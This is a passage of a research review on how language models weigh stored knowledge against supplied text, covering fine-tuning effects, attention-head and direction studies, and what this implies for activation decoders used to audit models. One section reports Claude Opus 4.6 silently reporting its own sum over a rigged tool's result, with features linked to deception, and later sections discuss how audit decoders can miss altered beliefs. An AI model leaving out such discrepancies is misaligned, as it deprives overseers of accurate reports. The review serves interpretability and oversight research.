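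Three of Jeripity Venkata's five models did much better under a similar instruction. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the contradicting sentence in at most 12 percent of cases. His test was easier because the contradiction was a single unsupported sentence, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and most questions had one correct answer. Sun and colleagues used questions with at least two defensible answers and passages that made a real case for the alternative. A model that reads a good argument on a disputed matter may change its answer even when the instructions ask for its own view, and that isn't obviously a mistake. GPT-5.2 would probably do better on a settled fact than the 33.7 percent suggests.

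Sun and colleagues also had a language model add an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right. When instructed to use its own knowledge, Mistral then did so 6.4 percent of the time, down from 18.4 percent. Its success rate when instructed to use the passage rose from 28.5 to 42.2 percent. Because the explanation made the passage longer, they ran a control that repeated the original passage until it was equally long. Repetition helped about as much as the explanation or more when the task was to follow the passage, and it did less harm when the task was to ignore the passage. Some of the explanation's apparent persuasive effect therefore comes from seeing the same claim again.

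Language models that grade answers are also swayed by their own knowledge. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether one can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer was yes. A model repeated the passage's advice, which implied yes, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 graded answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90. The same kind of error could occur in any decoder experiment that uses a language model as its grader.

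### The wording of a claim

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and showed them to models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. After telling a model that London is the capital of France, for example, they asked it whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as following the claim only if it answered yes to the first question and no to the second, because some models tend to answer no to everything. They used only facts for which the model answered both questions correctly when it saw no claim.

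Averaged over 16 models, six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance:

- talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- formal language
- appeals to an authority, such as the World Factbook
- suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France")
- emotional appeals

Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged claims and questions ranked significantly lower.

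Much of this is just correct reading. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't say that London is the capital, so a model that still answers Paris has understood the sentence, not overridden it. Suppositions are ambiguous in the opposite way, because someone who says "suppose London is the capital" and then asks for the capital may well want to hear London. A model that answers London has not necessarily changed its belief. Wordings that all assert the claim outright give clearer evidence. Tone did matter among these, even though a sentence is no more likely to be true because it is addressed to a child. The ranking shows which wordings work better than others, but not by how much.

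### Why some studies find stubborn models and others pliable ones

The studies seem to contradict each other. The fine-tuned models that Longpre and colleagues tested in 2021 often ignored the passage, whereas two later studies found that models follow it too readily.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped names were to blame. When a program replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the United States, the rest of the sentence, such as a mention of the Washington Monument, still points to the true answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer. Before that, they asked each model the question and had it explain its answer. They kept a case only if a separate program confirmed that the explanation and the new passage each supported their respective answers,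 and only if the model repeated its original answer when shown its own explanation as evidence.

When the evidence contained swapped names, the models mostly kept their own answers, despite instructions to use the evidence. When two coherent passages contradicted them, most changed their answers. On questions about well-defined facts, the memorization ratio was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT, 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 15.8 percent for PaLM 2, an earlier Google model. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer despite a coherent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to displace, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model.

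The results changed again when Xie and colleagues showed the models one passage for each side. GPT-4 kept its own answer in about 65 percent of cases and ChatGPT in 43 percent. Even when two passages contradicted GPT-4 and only one agreed with it, it kept its answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the supporting passage was the model's own earlier explanation, so it may have had an advantage beyond its content. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 33 percent of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 83 percent when it came last.

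*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that models depended even more on what they read. The study tested each model only on facts it had already answered correctly, and told it to combine the text with its own knowledge. When the two conflicted, most of the models still kept their own answer less than 10 percent of the time. Telling them to prefer their own knowledge in a conflict roughly doubled that rate. Models kept their own answers more often for common sense than for scientific facts.

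More surprisingly, models also set their knowledge aside when nothing contradicted it. Some questions needed one fact from a text and another from memory. For example, a text says only that someone called Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks the shape of the planet where he was born. On such questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24 percent of the time without a text and 63 percent of the time with a text that supplied the missing fact. Cheng and colleagues read 200 answers from cases where the model succeeded without the text but failed with it. In 93.5 percent of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, sometimes stating that the information was insufficient. The researchers suspect training is responsible, because its examples call for answers from a supplied text or from memory, but seldom from both.

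Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the text researchers gave the models. A text with a swapped name is weak evidence for the false answer because it still partly supports the original one. A coherent passage or an uncontradicted assertion is strong evidence. A model is more likely to keep its own answer if the prompt also includes something that favours it, such as a supporting passage or the model's earlier reply. Diluting the false text has a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 38 percent of cases instead of 58 percent.

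The studies also define failure differently. ClashEval counts copying a false dosage as a failure, whereas a test that tells the model to use only the passage penalizes it for not copying the dosage. If a model always gives some weight to both sources, the same behavior will look like too much reliance on the passage in the first test and too little in the second.

### Early results on size

The earliest evidence suggested that larger models rely more on memory. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and the memorization ratio rose with size on every set of questions they tried. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with swapped names, where Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B kept their own answers more often than the 7B models of the same families.

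With coherent passages, though, the difference nearly disappeared. On questions about well-defined facts, the ratio was 2.6 percent for Llama 2 7B and 3.0 percent for the 70B model. With mixed evidence, the difference sometimes reversed. When one passage supported the model's answer and two contradicted it, the 70B model kept its answer in 22 percent of cases and the 7B model in 35 percent. On the same questions, the larger Vicuna model kept its answer more often, in 50 percent of cases at 33B compared with 30 percent at 7B. On yes-or-no questions that took several steps of reasoning, the larger model in both families kept its answer less often.

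Model size can change both inputs to the odds calculation. Suppose a small model starts with odds of 5 to 1 for Tuesday, and its reading of the museum's notice favors Thursday by 10 to 1. It answers Thursday. A larger model retains more of its training text and starts with odds of 95 to 1 for Tuesday. If it reads the notice no better than the small model, it answers Tuesday. If it reads the notice better, so that the same notice favors Thursday by 400 to 1, it answers Thursday again. Better reading can also make a text less convincing. A model that connects the Washington Monument with Washington has more reason to reject London. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why their larger models resisted the swapped names.

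The Pythia experiments show both effects most clearly, because all six models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, learned from the same text. In the smallest model, context swayed answers about real subjects at least as much as answers about invented ones, which suggests that the model had hardly any firm knowledge of the real ones. The gap generally grew with size, as expected if priors become stronger. Larger models also distinguished more sharply between texts that mentioned the subject of the question and texts that didn't, so reading improved too. Most comparisons use only real facts, so they can't separate these effects. Invented subjects, like those in Basmov and colleagues' reading tests, allow reading to be measured separately.

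### Newer models

The newest results on model size are still mixed. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false claims less often than smaller ones. The chat version of the smallest Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, followed almost all of them. But the chat versions of Qwen3 followed most claims at every size from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Llama 3 models also tended to follow claims less often than models of similar size from the other families, so the family can matter as much as the size.

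Sun and colleagues also found that the effect of size differed between model families. When told to answer from its own knowledge despite a passage that plausibly contradicted it, OLMo 2 did so 12 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters and 32 percent at 13 billion. Qwen2.5 fell from 49 percent at 7 billion to 26 percent at 14 billion. The larger Qwen also followed the passage more often when told to (70 percent versus 47 percent), so it gave the passage more weight under either instruction. These comparisons are rough because each model had its own set of questions, and the smaller OLMo's set was tiny.

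One possible explanation is that better reading helps little when the text is a single false sentence about a capital city, so a large model's stronger prior decides the outcome, while a long, realistic passage gives a better reader more evidence to use. That would fit Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but not OLMo 2 or Qwen3.

Frontier models can hardly be compared by size, because companies don't publish how large they are. But the strongest models still have the problem. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore a plausible contradiction, its score fell more than those of any of the smaller models, though it also had further to fall because it started with the highest score.

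There is little evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The one direct result is from 2024 and already dated. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview kept its own answer against conflicting text more often than the other models they tested. When the text was irrelevant, it chose "unknown" in only 6 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o. But o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in more than its use of reasoning steps, so the steps may not be the cause of these differences.

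Some indirect evidence suggests that they are. Cheng and colleagues also found that ordinary models kept their own answers more often when told to write down what they knew before answering than when told to prefer their own knowledge. A reasoning model may do the same unprompted, and its written answer then serves as additional evidence, much like the earlier reply in Jeripity Venkata's conversations. But reasoning can also improve reading. In the coin-toss experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues, models weighed the evidence far more accurately after writing down the counts. Like size, reasoning could therefore strengthen either side. None of the 2026 measurements separates the two effects by running one model on the same conflicts with its reasoning switched on and off.

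## How fine-tuning shifts the balance, and where the two sources compete

A model's confidence in its own answers and its skill at reading both come from training, and even a short final stage of training can change which one prevails. Developers turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant by fine-tuning it on many thousands of requests paired with good replies, a process called instruction tuning. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that this tuning makes a model keep more closely to its context only at first, even though many of the requests include a text to work from.

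### Reliance on the context rises, then falls

They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public collections of instructions, called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, and tested the models repeatedly along the way. Three of the tests set the context against what the models already knew:

- biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped names and achievements
- 400 questions about passages describing world events that never happened
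- requests to finish a famous saying with the wrong word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy"

During fine-tuning on TULU, the share of Llama 2's answers that followed the context rose from 30 to 60 percent, then fell to about 35. On the invented world events, it rose from 40 to almost 90 percent before declining. The model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension improved throughout, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the decline. The same pattern appeared in all three model families and with all three collections, and telling the models to put the context first did not prevent it.

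Goyal and colleagues call this context-parametric inversion. Reliance on the context often peaked long before the model had seen every training example once, so the decline doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse at everything else.

### Examples that memory can answer

Goyal and colleagues tested two possible reasons why the models relied less on the context after fine-tuning, and the drop persisted in both tests. To check whether fine-tuning had taught the models more facts, which then clashed with the test passages, they removed the 5 percent of Alpaca that mentioned countries or their capitals and tested Llama 2 on false claims about capitals. To check whether too few of the examples came with a text, they kept only the 30 percent or so that did. The drop also occurred with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection in which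 every passage contains the answer word for word.

The deciding factor was whether the model needed the text to answer. Goyal and colleagues call examples where it does context-critical. For instance, a model has to read that Emmy loved playing the violin to know which instrument Emmy played, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory. The true-or-false questions used to train activation oracles have a similar weakness. A less obvious case is a request to list a country's top five goalscorers. The model needs the context only for the first name, because during training it sees the correct beginning of each reply and can continue the list from there.

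To explain why such examples do harm only later, Goyal and colleagues analysed a network with a single attention layer. Leaving out a minor term, it scores each possible answer a as follows:

score(a) = A_c · v_c(a) + A_s · v_s(a)

A_c is the attention on the context and A_s the attention on the subject of the question. The terms v_c(a) and v_s(a) are the support that each of them gives to the answer. Parametric knowledge enters through v_s, because the word "Louvre" by itself supports Tuesday. In training, each example pushes the weights with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct reply. The process then runs like this:

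1. At the start, the model does badly on the Emmy examples, so they push hardest. Only the context can supply their answers, so attention on the context rises.
2. Soon the model gets these examples right, and they barely push any more.
3. Most of the remaining push now comes from the Einstein examples. In these, the subject supports the answer even more strongly than the context does, so moving attention back to the subject makes the correct reply more probable.
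4. When a text later contradicts a known fact, the extra attention on the subject favours the stored answer.

In an invented example, the model starts with a probability of 0.05 for the correct reply in the Emmy examples and 0.80 in the Einstein examples, so the forces are 0.95 and 0.20. Once the probabilities reach 0.99 and 0.90, the forces are 0.01 and 0.10, and the Einstein examples push ten times as hard as the Emmy examples. Training can also store the new facts in the model. Once the model has memorized that Emmy played the violin, it no longer needs the sentence, and the Emmy example works like an Einstein example.

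The proof covers only two training steps, at a suitably chosen learning rate, in a network far simpler than Llama 2. An experiment gives better evidence. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of Alpaca whose replies were easiest to predict without the accompanying text, reliance on the context barely fell during tuning. The same filter prevented the fall on SQuAD. The smaller training set can't be the reason, since cutting Alpaca to less than a third had not helped. Llama's average attention on the context also rose and then fell during tuning, as the analysis predicts. However, information from the context spreads to other positions in a deep network, and Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the attention pattern.

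### Remedies and their costs

Filtering works only if the data separate the request from the text, and many datasets don't. It also lowered scores on ordinary tests. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies.

One remedy was to add passages with names swapped using Longpre and colleagues' method, so that relying on memory would produce wrong answers during training. When these passages amounted to 10 percent as much data as Alpaca, Llama 2 followed the altered biographies considerably more often. It did no better on the famous sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76 to 62 percent, probably because the swapped passages had taught it to avoid true answers. With TULU, the added passages amounted to only 1 percent and neither helped nor hurt much. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless uses training examples of this kind to keep models from ignoring the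 documents they retrieve.

The other remedy was to train only the weights that control where attention goes and freeze those that determine what information it carries, so that the model would learn fewer new facts. This helped with the invented world events but not with the biographies or the sayings, and scores on ordinary tests fell again.

Other researchers put more of the blame on how rarely instructions depend on a supplied text. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models get worse at using such a text when the prompt has the chat format, with its markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Requests that depended on a text were rare in the three collections they examined, so they suspect that models learn to give the user's words too little weight. During tuning, they added a special token to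 the requests that did depend on a text. The tuned models then made better use of what the user had supplied when the prompt included that token. This fits the Alpaca results if one counts only the examples where the model needs the text, since adding texts it can do without doesn't help.

Training can also shift the balance toward the input. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, compared models tuned on examples with and without supporting texts. Those tuned with texts kept to their input more closely but stored less knowledge in their weights and used less of it. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna 7B, an early chat model, on tasks that depended on a text made it more faithful to its input but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9 percent. Shorter replies explained only part of that drop.

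The models Goyal and colleagues tuned date from 2023, and the leading developers have changed their training a great deal since. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, current models followed a lone contradicting sentence almost every time, so their reliance on context may never have fallen, or later training may have restored it. The explanation should still apply wherever a model learns from examples it could also answer from memory.

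### Separate heads for memory and context

Fine-tuning changes the whole network. To find where in the network the two answers compete, researchers switch off or overwrite individual parts and check which answer the network gives. Many began with attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights for selecting earlier tokens and copying information from them.

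Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1,200 heads, and the similar GPT-J. They showed the models a false sentence, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. They used only countries whose capitals the models knew. Switching off one part after another suggested three stages:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks (the small networks that work on each position separately) enrich the words of the prompt, so that the vector at "France" comes to contain facts about France.
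2. Attention carries the question to the last token, where the answer has to appear.
3. In the middle and late layers, some heads bring Paris to the last token, drawing on the vector at "France", while others copy Rome from the false sentence.

Jin and colleagues named the two groups of heads in the third stage "memory heads" and "context heads". To identify a context head, they ran the model a second time with a meaningless token in place of "Rome". They copied one head's output from that run into the normal run and held all other heads fixed. If this made Rome less likely relative to Paris, the head had been carrying information about Rome.

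Jin and colleagues then pruned heads by setting their output to zero. Averaged over eight models, pruning context heads raised the share of stored answers on capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and pruning memory heads raised the share of answers from the text from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Heads selected on capitals also affected other kinds of question, though often less. On a set of questions about countries, pruning raised GPT-2 XL's share of stored answers only from 37.2 to 50.9 percent. The researchers caution that the pruned heads may have other functions, and say they did not measure what else the models had lost.

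They found that when the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6 percent of the time. It seemed to copy that answer from the true sentence rather than recall it from its weights. But the model's knowledge may have determined which sentence it copied from, so the answer may have depended on both memory and context.

### The same heads carry both

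The same head can lower the probability of the text's answer in one conflict and raise it in another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed this with Gemma 2B in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They first used a single false sentence and ranked the heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the text's answer. For the top four, the increase was between 0.11 and 0.18. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent passage that argued for the same false answer. Removing one of those four heads now lowered the probability by 0.17, and removing another lowered it by 0.13.

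Removing more heads did not always make the stored answer more likely. Under a coherent false passage, Gemma gave its stored answer a probability of only 0.03. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. But when all ten heads whose individual removal had helped were removed together, the probability was only 0.14. Removing an early head changes what later heads receive, so a head that had hindered the stored answer may start to support it. *Memory vs. Context?*, a 2026 study of factual recall, concludes that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

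Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice. In the first run, they left the network unchanged and recorded the outputs of a few selected heads. In the second, they added or subtracted scaled copies of these recordings. The corrections therefore come from an undisturbed run and don't depend on how removing one head changes the others. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma then gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

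| Intervention | No conflicting text | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Pruning heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Running twice | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

As the last column shows, Gemma almost never gave the true answer after reading a coherent false passage, but correcting a handful of heads restored that answer in most cases. The knowledge was therefore still present and accessible. The method can also make models rely more on the text. On five sets of tasks where they were supposed to follow the text, it raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 66.2 percent for Gemma and from 34.9 to 66.6 percent for Llama 2 7B.

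To explain why heads would end up with both jobs, Li and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that learns to recall facts and to copy words from its input. They showed that ordinary training can build both abilities into the same head. When a prompt calls for both, the stored answer wins if

e^(C₂) · C₄ > e^(C₁) · C₃

Here C₂ measures how strongly the subject attracts attention, and C₄ measures how strongly the head turns that subject into the stored answer. C₁ and C₃ measure the same two things for the word in the text. Each side is attention multiplied by support, as in the formula of Goyal and colleagues. When a language model turns scores into probabilities, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds between them. The attention formulas therefore suggest a simple way a network could do something like the odds calculation. In this picture, a famous fact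 raises C₄, and a more persuasive text raises the text's side.

### Feed-forward layers

Attention moves information between positions, but many researchers locate the stored facts themselves in the feed-forward networks. One can write such a network as a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · vⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(x · kⱼ)

Each neuron compares the incoming vector x with a pattern kⱼ. The function σ turns the match into an activity aⱼ, and the network adds the neuron's vector vⱼ in proportion to aⱼ. If the pattern stands for the Louvre, for example, vⱼ might push the output towards Tuesday.

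Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, measured the share of active neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. In a band of middle-to-late layers, more neurons were active for answers that contradicted a document than for answers that agreed with it. But the answers were the ones the model had given most often without any document, and the documents were accurate, so any answer that contradicted them was also wrong. The extra activity might therefore accompany wrong beliefs in general, rather than the model's own knowledge overriding the document.

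Huang and colleagues also silenced the feed-forward networks in the eight layers where the difference was largest, which made the contradicting answers less probable. They then tested the model on six sets of questions where its original answer was wrong and the document was right. On average, silencing reduced the share of responses that matched the original answer from 10.9 to 6.3 percent and increased the share that matched the document from 63.4 to 68.6 percent. Fine-tuning the model to follow the document had nearly the same effect without silencing, with 7.0 percent matching the original answer and 69.5 percent matching the document. Doing both lowered matches with the original answer to 6.2 percent and left matches with the document at 69.5 percent.

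The choice of layers mattered slightly. Combined with the same fine-tuning, silencing eight random feed-forward networks left old beliefs at 7.2 percent, no better than silencing none. Silencing attention instead gave 6.8 percent. Silencing whole layers lowered the figure to 6.0 percent, but the model then gave the document's answer only 62.5 percent of the time. When Huang and colleagues silenced ten feed-forward networks, the use of documents also dropped sharply. These layers evidently help the model recall facts, but the model also needs some of them to read documents.

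In GPT-2 XL, Jin and colleagues found that disabling late feed-forward networks made little or no difference to the answer. This may be compatible with the Llama result, since the models are very different and the effect in Llama was small. The evidence that feed-forward layers resolve conflicts is still weaker than the evidence that attention does.

### A single direction

Heads and feed-forward layers supply the candidate answers, but the choice between them could happen elsewhere. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where it happens by comparing prompts that differed only in an instruction. Both prompts said that the capital of France is London and asked for the capital, but the first included an instruction to ignore the context and the second an instruction to use only the context. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples,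 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct nearly always answered Paris to the first and London to the second.

The researchers then copied the outputs of attention layers from one run into the other at the last token. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they tracked the answers across layers with a version of Patchscopes, London became probable only after layer 24. So layers 12 to 16 apparently passed on which source to use, and later layers retrieved the answer from that source. Patchscopes can add information of its own, so the timing is less certain than the switch, which is visible in the final output.

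A choice between two sources needs very little room in an activation of several thousand numbers. Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction u at layer 16 that would control it, and replaced the activation h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c · u

The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the last replaces it with a chosen value c, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They set c to 6 for context and −6 for memory, and dropped the instruction from the prompt. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly at both settings. The tuned model scored 83 percent, compared with 95 percent with written instructions.

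The direction also worked in models without this training. With it, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 73 percent, far more than with instructions. The base model scored zero without examples, but with ten in the prompt it did better with the direction than with instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Among the Llama versions they tested, those that followed the instructions better also showed a larger difference along u between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908.

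These results make it likely that the direction existed before fine-tuning and that the models use it when told which source to prefer. They are weaker evidence about override, where nobody has told the model to ignore its context. Testing this would require measuring the value along u in ordinary conflicts and checking whether it predicts the model's answer. The direction also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the text than when it had to reason further from a false premise. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* found that models often fall back on their stored knowledge alone when they have to reason this way.

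If an early signal determines which source later layers use, that might also explain why heads seemed to change roles in Gemma 2B. A head that can fetch either answer would look like a memory head in one conflict and a context head in another. Minder and colleagues suspect that layer 24 of Llama works this way, because they could transfer neither the stored answer nor the text's answer between runs without it. Nobody has established that this explains the role changes in Gemma, and the two experiments used different models.

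### Claude Opus 4.6 and the rigged tool

Nearly all of this work concerns models with at most 13 billion parameters. The one well-documented case from a much larger model is the calculation in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out 491, received 492 from a rigged tool, and reported 491 without comment. It came up in the audit before the model's release, after automated tests had shown that Opus sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. Anthropic used both activation oracles and attribution graphs in that audit.

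An attribution graph breaks activations into features, which are directions that researchers can often match with a concept. It then uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a given output word. In the graph for this answer, features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before Opus had called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. As Opus wrote its answer, it attended to both places but more strongly to the problem, so it gave its own result instead of the tool's.

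The case meets all four conditions for override, since the feature for 92 shows that Opus had taken in the tool's result. But Opus had computed 491 from the question using its knowledge of arithmetic, rather than recalling it as a stored fact like the Louvre's closing day. The result was then available in its activations at the question's tokens, so both candidates reached the final answer in the same way, through attention to earlier positions. GPT-2 XL similarly copied the true capital from a sentence once one was available. The case also resembles the conversations in which a model's earlier reply made it more resistant to a new source, except that Opus never wrote its earlier answer down.

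Opus might also have been hiding the discrepancy on purpose. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive. The prompt may have contributed to Opus's silence by stating that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, although it also instructed Opus to report results accurately.

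Opus gave the correct sum, so its mistake was leaving out the disagreement. An attribution graph is also only an estimate, and it covers a single answer. A direct test would weaken the "ends with 91" features and check whether Opus then reported 492.

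## What the findings on text predict for activation decoders

The experiments on text tested models that read sentences, whereas an activation decoder reads vectors. Applying the results to decoders takes an argument with four premises:

1. A decoder is a language model with beliefs of its own.
2. An injected activation is context for that model.
3. Language models tend to keep a confident belief when the context gives only weak evidence against it.
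4. Activations often give only weak evidence of what the target believes.

If all four hold, a decoder will tend to report its own belief where that belief is strong and the activation's evidence is weak.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true almost by construction, since the decoder is usually a copy of the target's base model with an adapter. The adapter could still change how much the decoder relies on its own knowledge, just as instruction tuning first raised and then lowered models' reliance on text.

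The second premise holds mechanically, because once a vector sits at a placeholder, the decoder's later layers can attend to it as they would to a word. But an activation isn't a statement like the museum's notice. The vector at "Louvre" mixes information about the museum, the city and the sentence so far with the target's predictions of the next word. Even if one component represents Thursday, no grammar marks it as the closing day, or as something the target believes rather than something it has only read. In Claude Opus 4.6, features for its own sum and for the rigged tool's result were active at the same time, and a decoder reading both would have had to work out which one Opus accepted.

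An activation may also carry the topic without the belief. A target that reads "We met outside the Louvre" may never retrieve the closing day, because it doesn't need that fact to process the sentence. An auditor who suspects override therefore needs other evidence that the activation contained Thursday, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers.

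The third premise depends heavily on the fourth. Current models almost always accept a single plain assertion, even about a famous fact, so text experiments predict override only if activations are much less convincing than sentences. Some indirect evidence suggests they are. Bauer and colleagues improved their oracles with changes that included a stronger injection, which should make little difference if the activation already outweighed everything else.

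The premises also leave out a difference in what is being asked. In the text experiments, the passage and the model's memory usually give rival answers to one question, whereas an auditor asks what the target believes, and the decoder's own belief about the museum is at most a clue to that. Models can respect such a distinction in text, since the ones Jeripity Venkata tested followed a document nearly every time when told to answer only from it. A decoder that understood the auditor's question would therefore set its own belief aside unless it had reason to think the target shared it.

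### Why the decoder's own belief is often a good guess

The target usually shares the decoder's knowledge. Suppose fine-tuning has changed what a target model believes about 10 of 1,000 common facts. A decoder that recognises each topic and answers from its own memory is right about the other 990. A second decoder reads the target's beliefs but misreads one in twenty, so it is right about only 950 or so. The first decoder scores higher but misses all ten changes, while the second probably finds nine or ten.

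The odds calculation gives the same result for a single fact. For a fact picked at random, the odds are 99 to 1 that the target still holds the original belief. If the activation favours an alteration by 20 to 1, the odds still favour the original belief by about 5 to 1, and Tuesday is the sensible answer because most models would give it.

Auditors don't pick facts at random, though. If they have reason to suspect half the facts on their list, the odds of an alteration start at 1 to 1, and the same activation raises them to 20 to 1. The decoder cannot determine from the activation which kind of list a fact came from, so a habit that works on ordinary models will fail in the cases an audit is meant to find.

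Shared knowledge can't help with things that vary between conversations or models, such as a user's name or a secret word. The decoder has no prior knowledge of these, but it may still favour some answers over others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether NLAs could find a particular word in each of several fine-tuned models. For one Qwen model, 40 percent of the descriptions mentioned "book" when the word was something else. This bias also made the method look unusually good on the models whose word was "book".

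### What training rewards

Training could teach a decoder not to rely on its own beliefs, but only with examples where they lead to a wrong answer. Let d be the share of training examples in which the decoder's memory gives the wrong answer, and e the share in which its reading of the target does. Training favours memory as long as

d < e

For activation oracles, d is close to zero on questions about what the target knows, because all the training activations come from the unaltered model. Any imperfect reader has an e above zero. Reading the belief also takes more work than recalling the answer, because the decoder has to identify the topic from the activation in both cases, but reading requires it to extract the belief as well.

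The true-or-false examples can even penalise an accurate reading. Each label records whether the statement is true, so if the target accepts a false statement, a decoder that correctly reports this is marked wrong.

One objection is that the oracle can't do most of its training from memory. The largest part is context prediction, in which the tokens it must write never overlap with those that produced the activations. It can't work out from general knowledge which of countless texts the target was given. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether this task itself helps. They kept the total at 400,000 examples and gave 60 percent of them to context prediction, which left fewer for question-and-answer data. The oracle improved on most of their evaluations.

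This refutes the idea that an oracle can ignore its activations, but not the narrower claim that it supplies beliefs from memory. Context prediction trains the oracle to infer the surrounding text. If the next words are "is closed on Tuesdays", an oracle that has identified the Louvre can produce them from its own knowledge. The data from Pan and colleagues have a similar limit. The decoder must read from the activations that the target was told to talk like a pirate, because general knowledge doesn't reveal it. But that instruction came from a prompt, not from altered weights.

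Training therefore teaches a decoder to read information that changes from text to text, but lets it answer from its own knowledge when the information stays the same. It should recover a new statement in the target's context more easily than a falsehood fine-tuned into the target's weights.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Researchers worried about a problem of this form before activation decoders existed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looked fine. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. A second part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer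 questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would give all of those answers correctly:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. It would report the theft.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. It would report that the diamond is safe.

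The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training example, so they have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this method rules out training finding the human simulator. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

An activation decoder corresponds to the reporter, and the target to the predictor. A decoder that recovers the text and adds its own beliefs acts like the human simulator, except that it reports what the decoder would believe instead of what a person would. The original worry was about a predictor that knows more than its overseers, whereas a fine-tuned target may simply believe something different. In both cases, answers based on the model's beliefs differ from answers based on the person's or decoder's beliefs only where nobody has provided labels.

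A later proposal for the vault problem was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state like a random number to choose among the situations that fit the video. Likewise, a decoder's answer may change with the activation without describing what the target believes.

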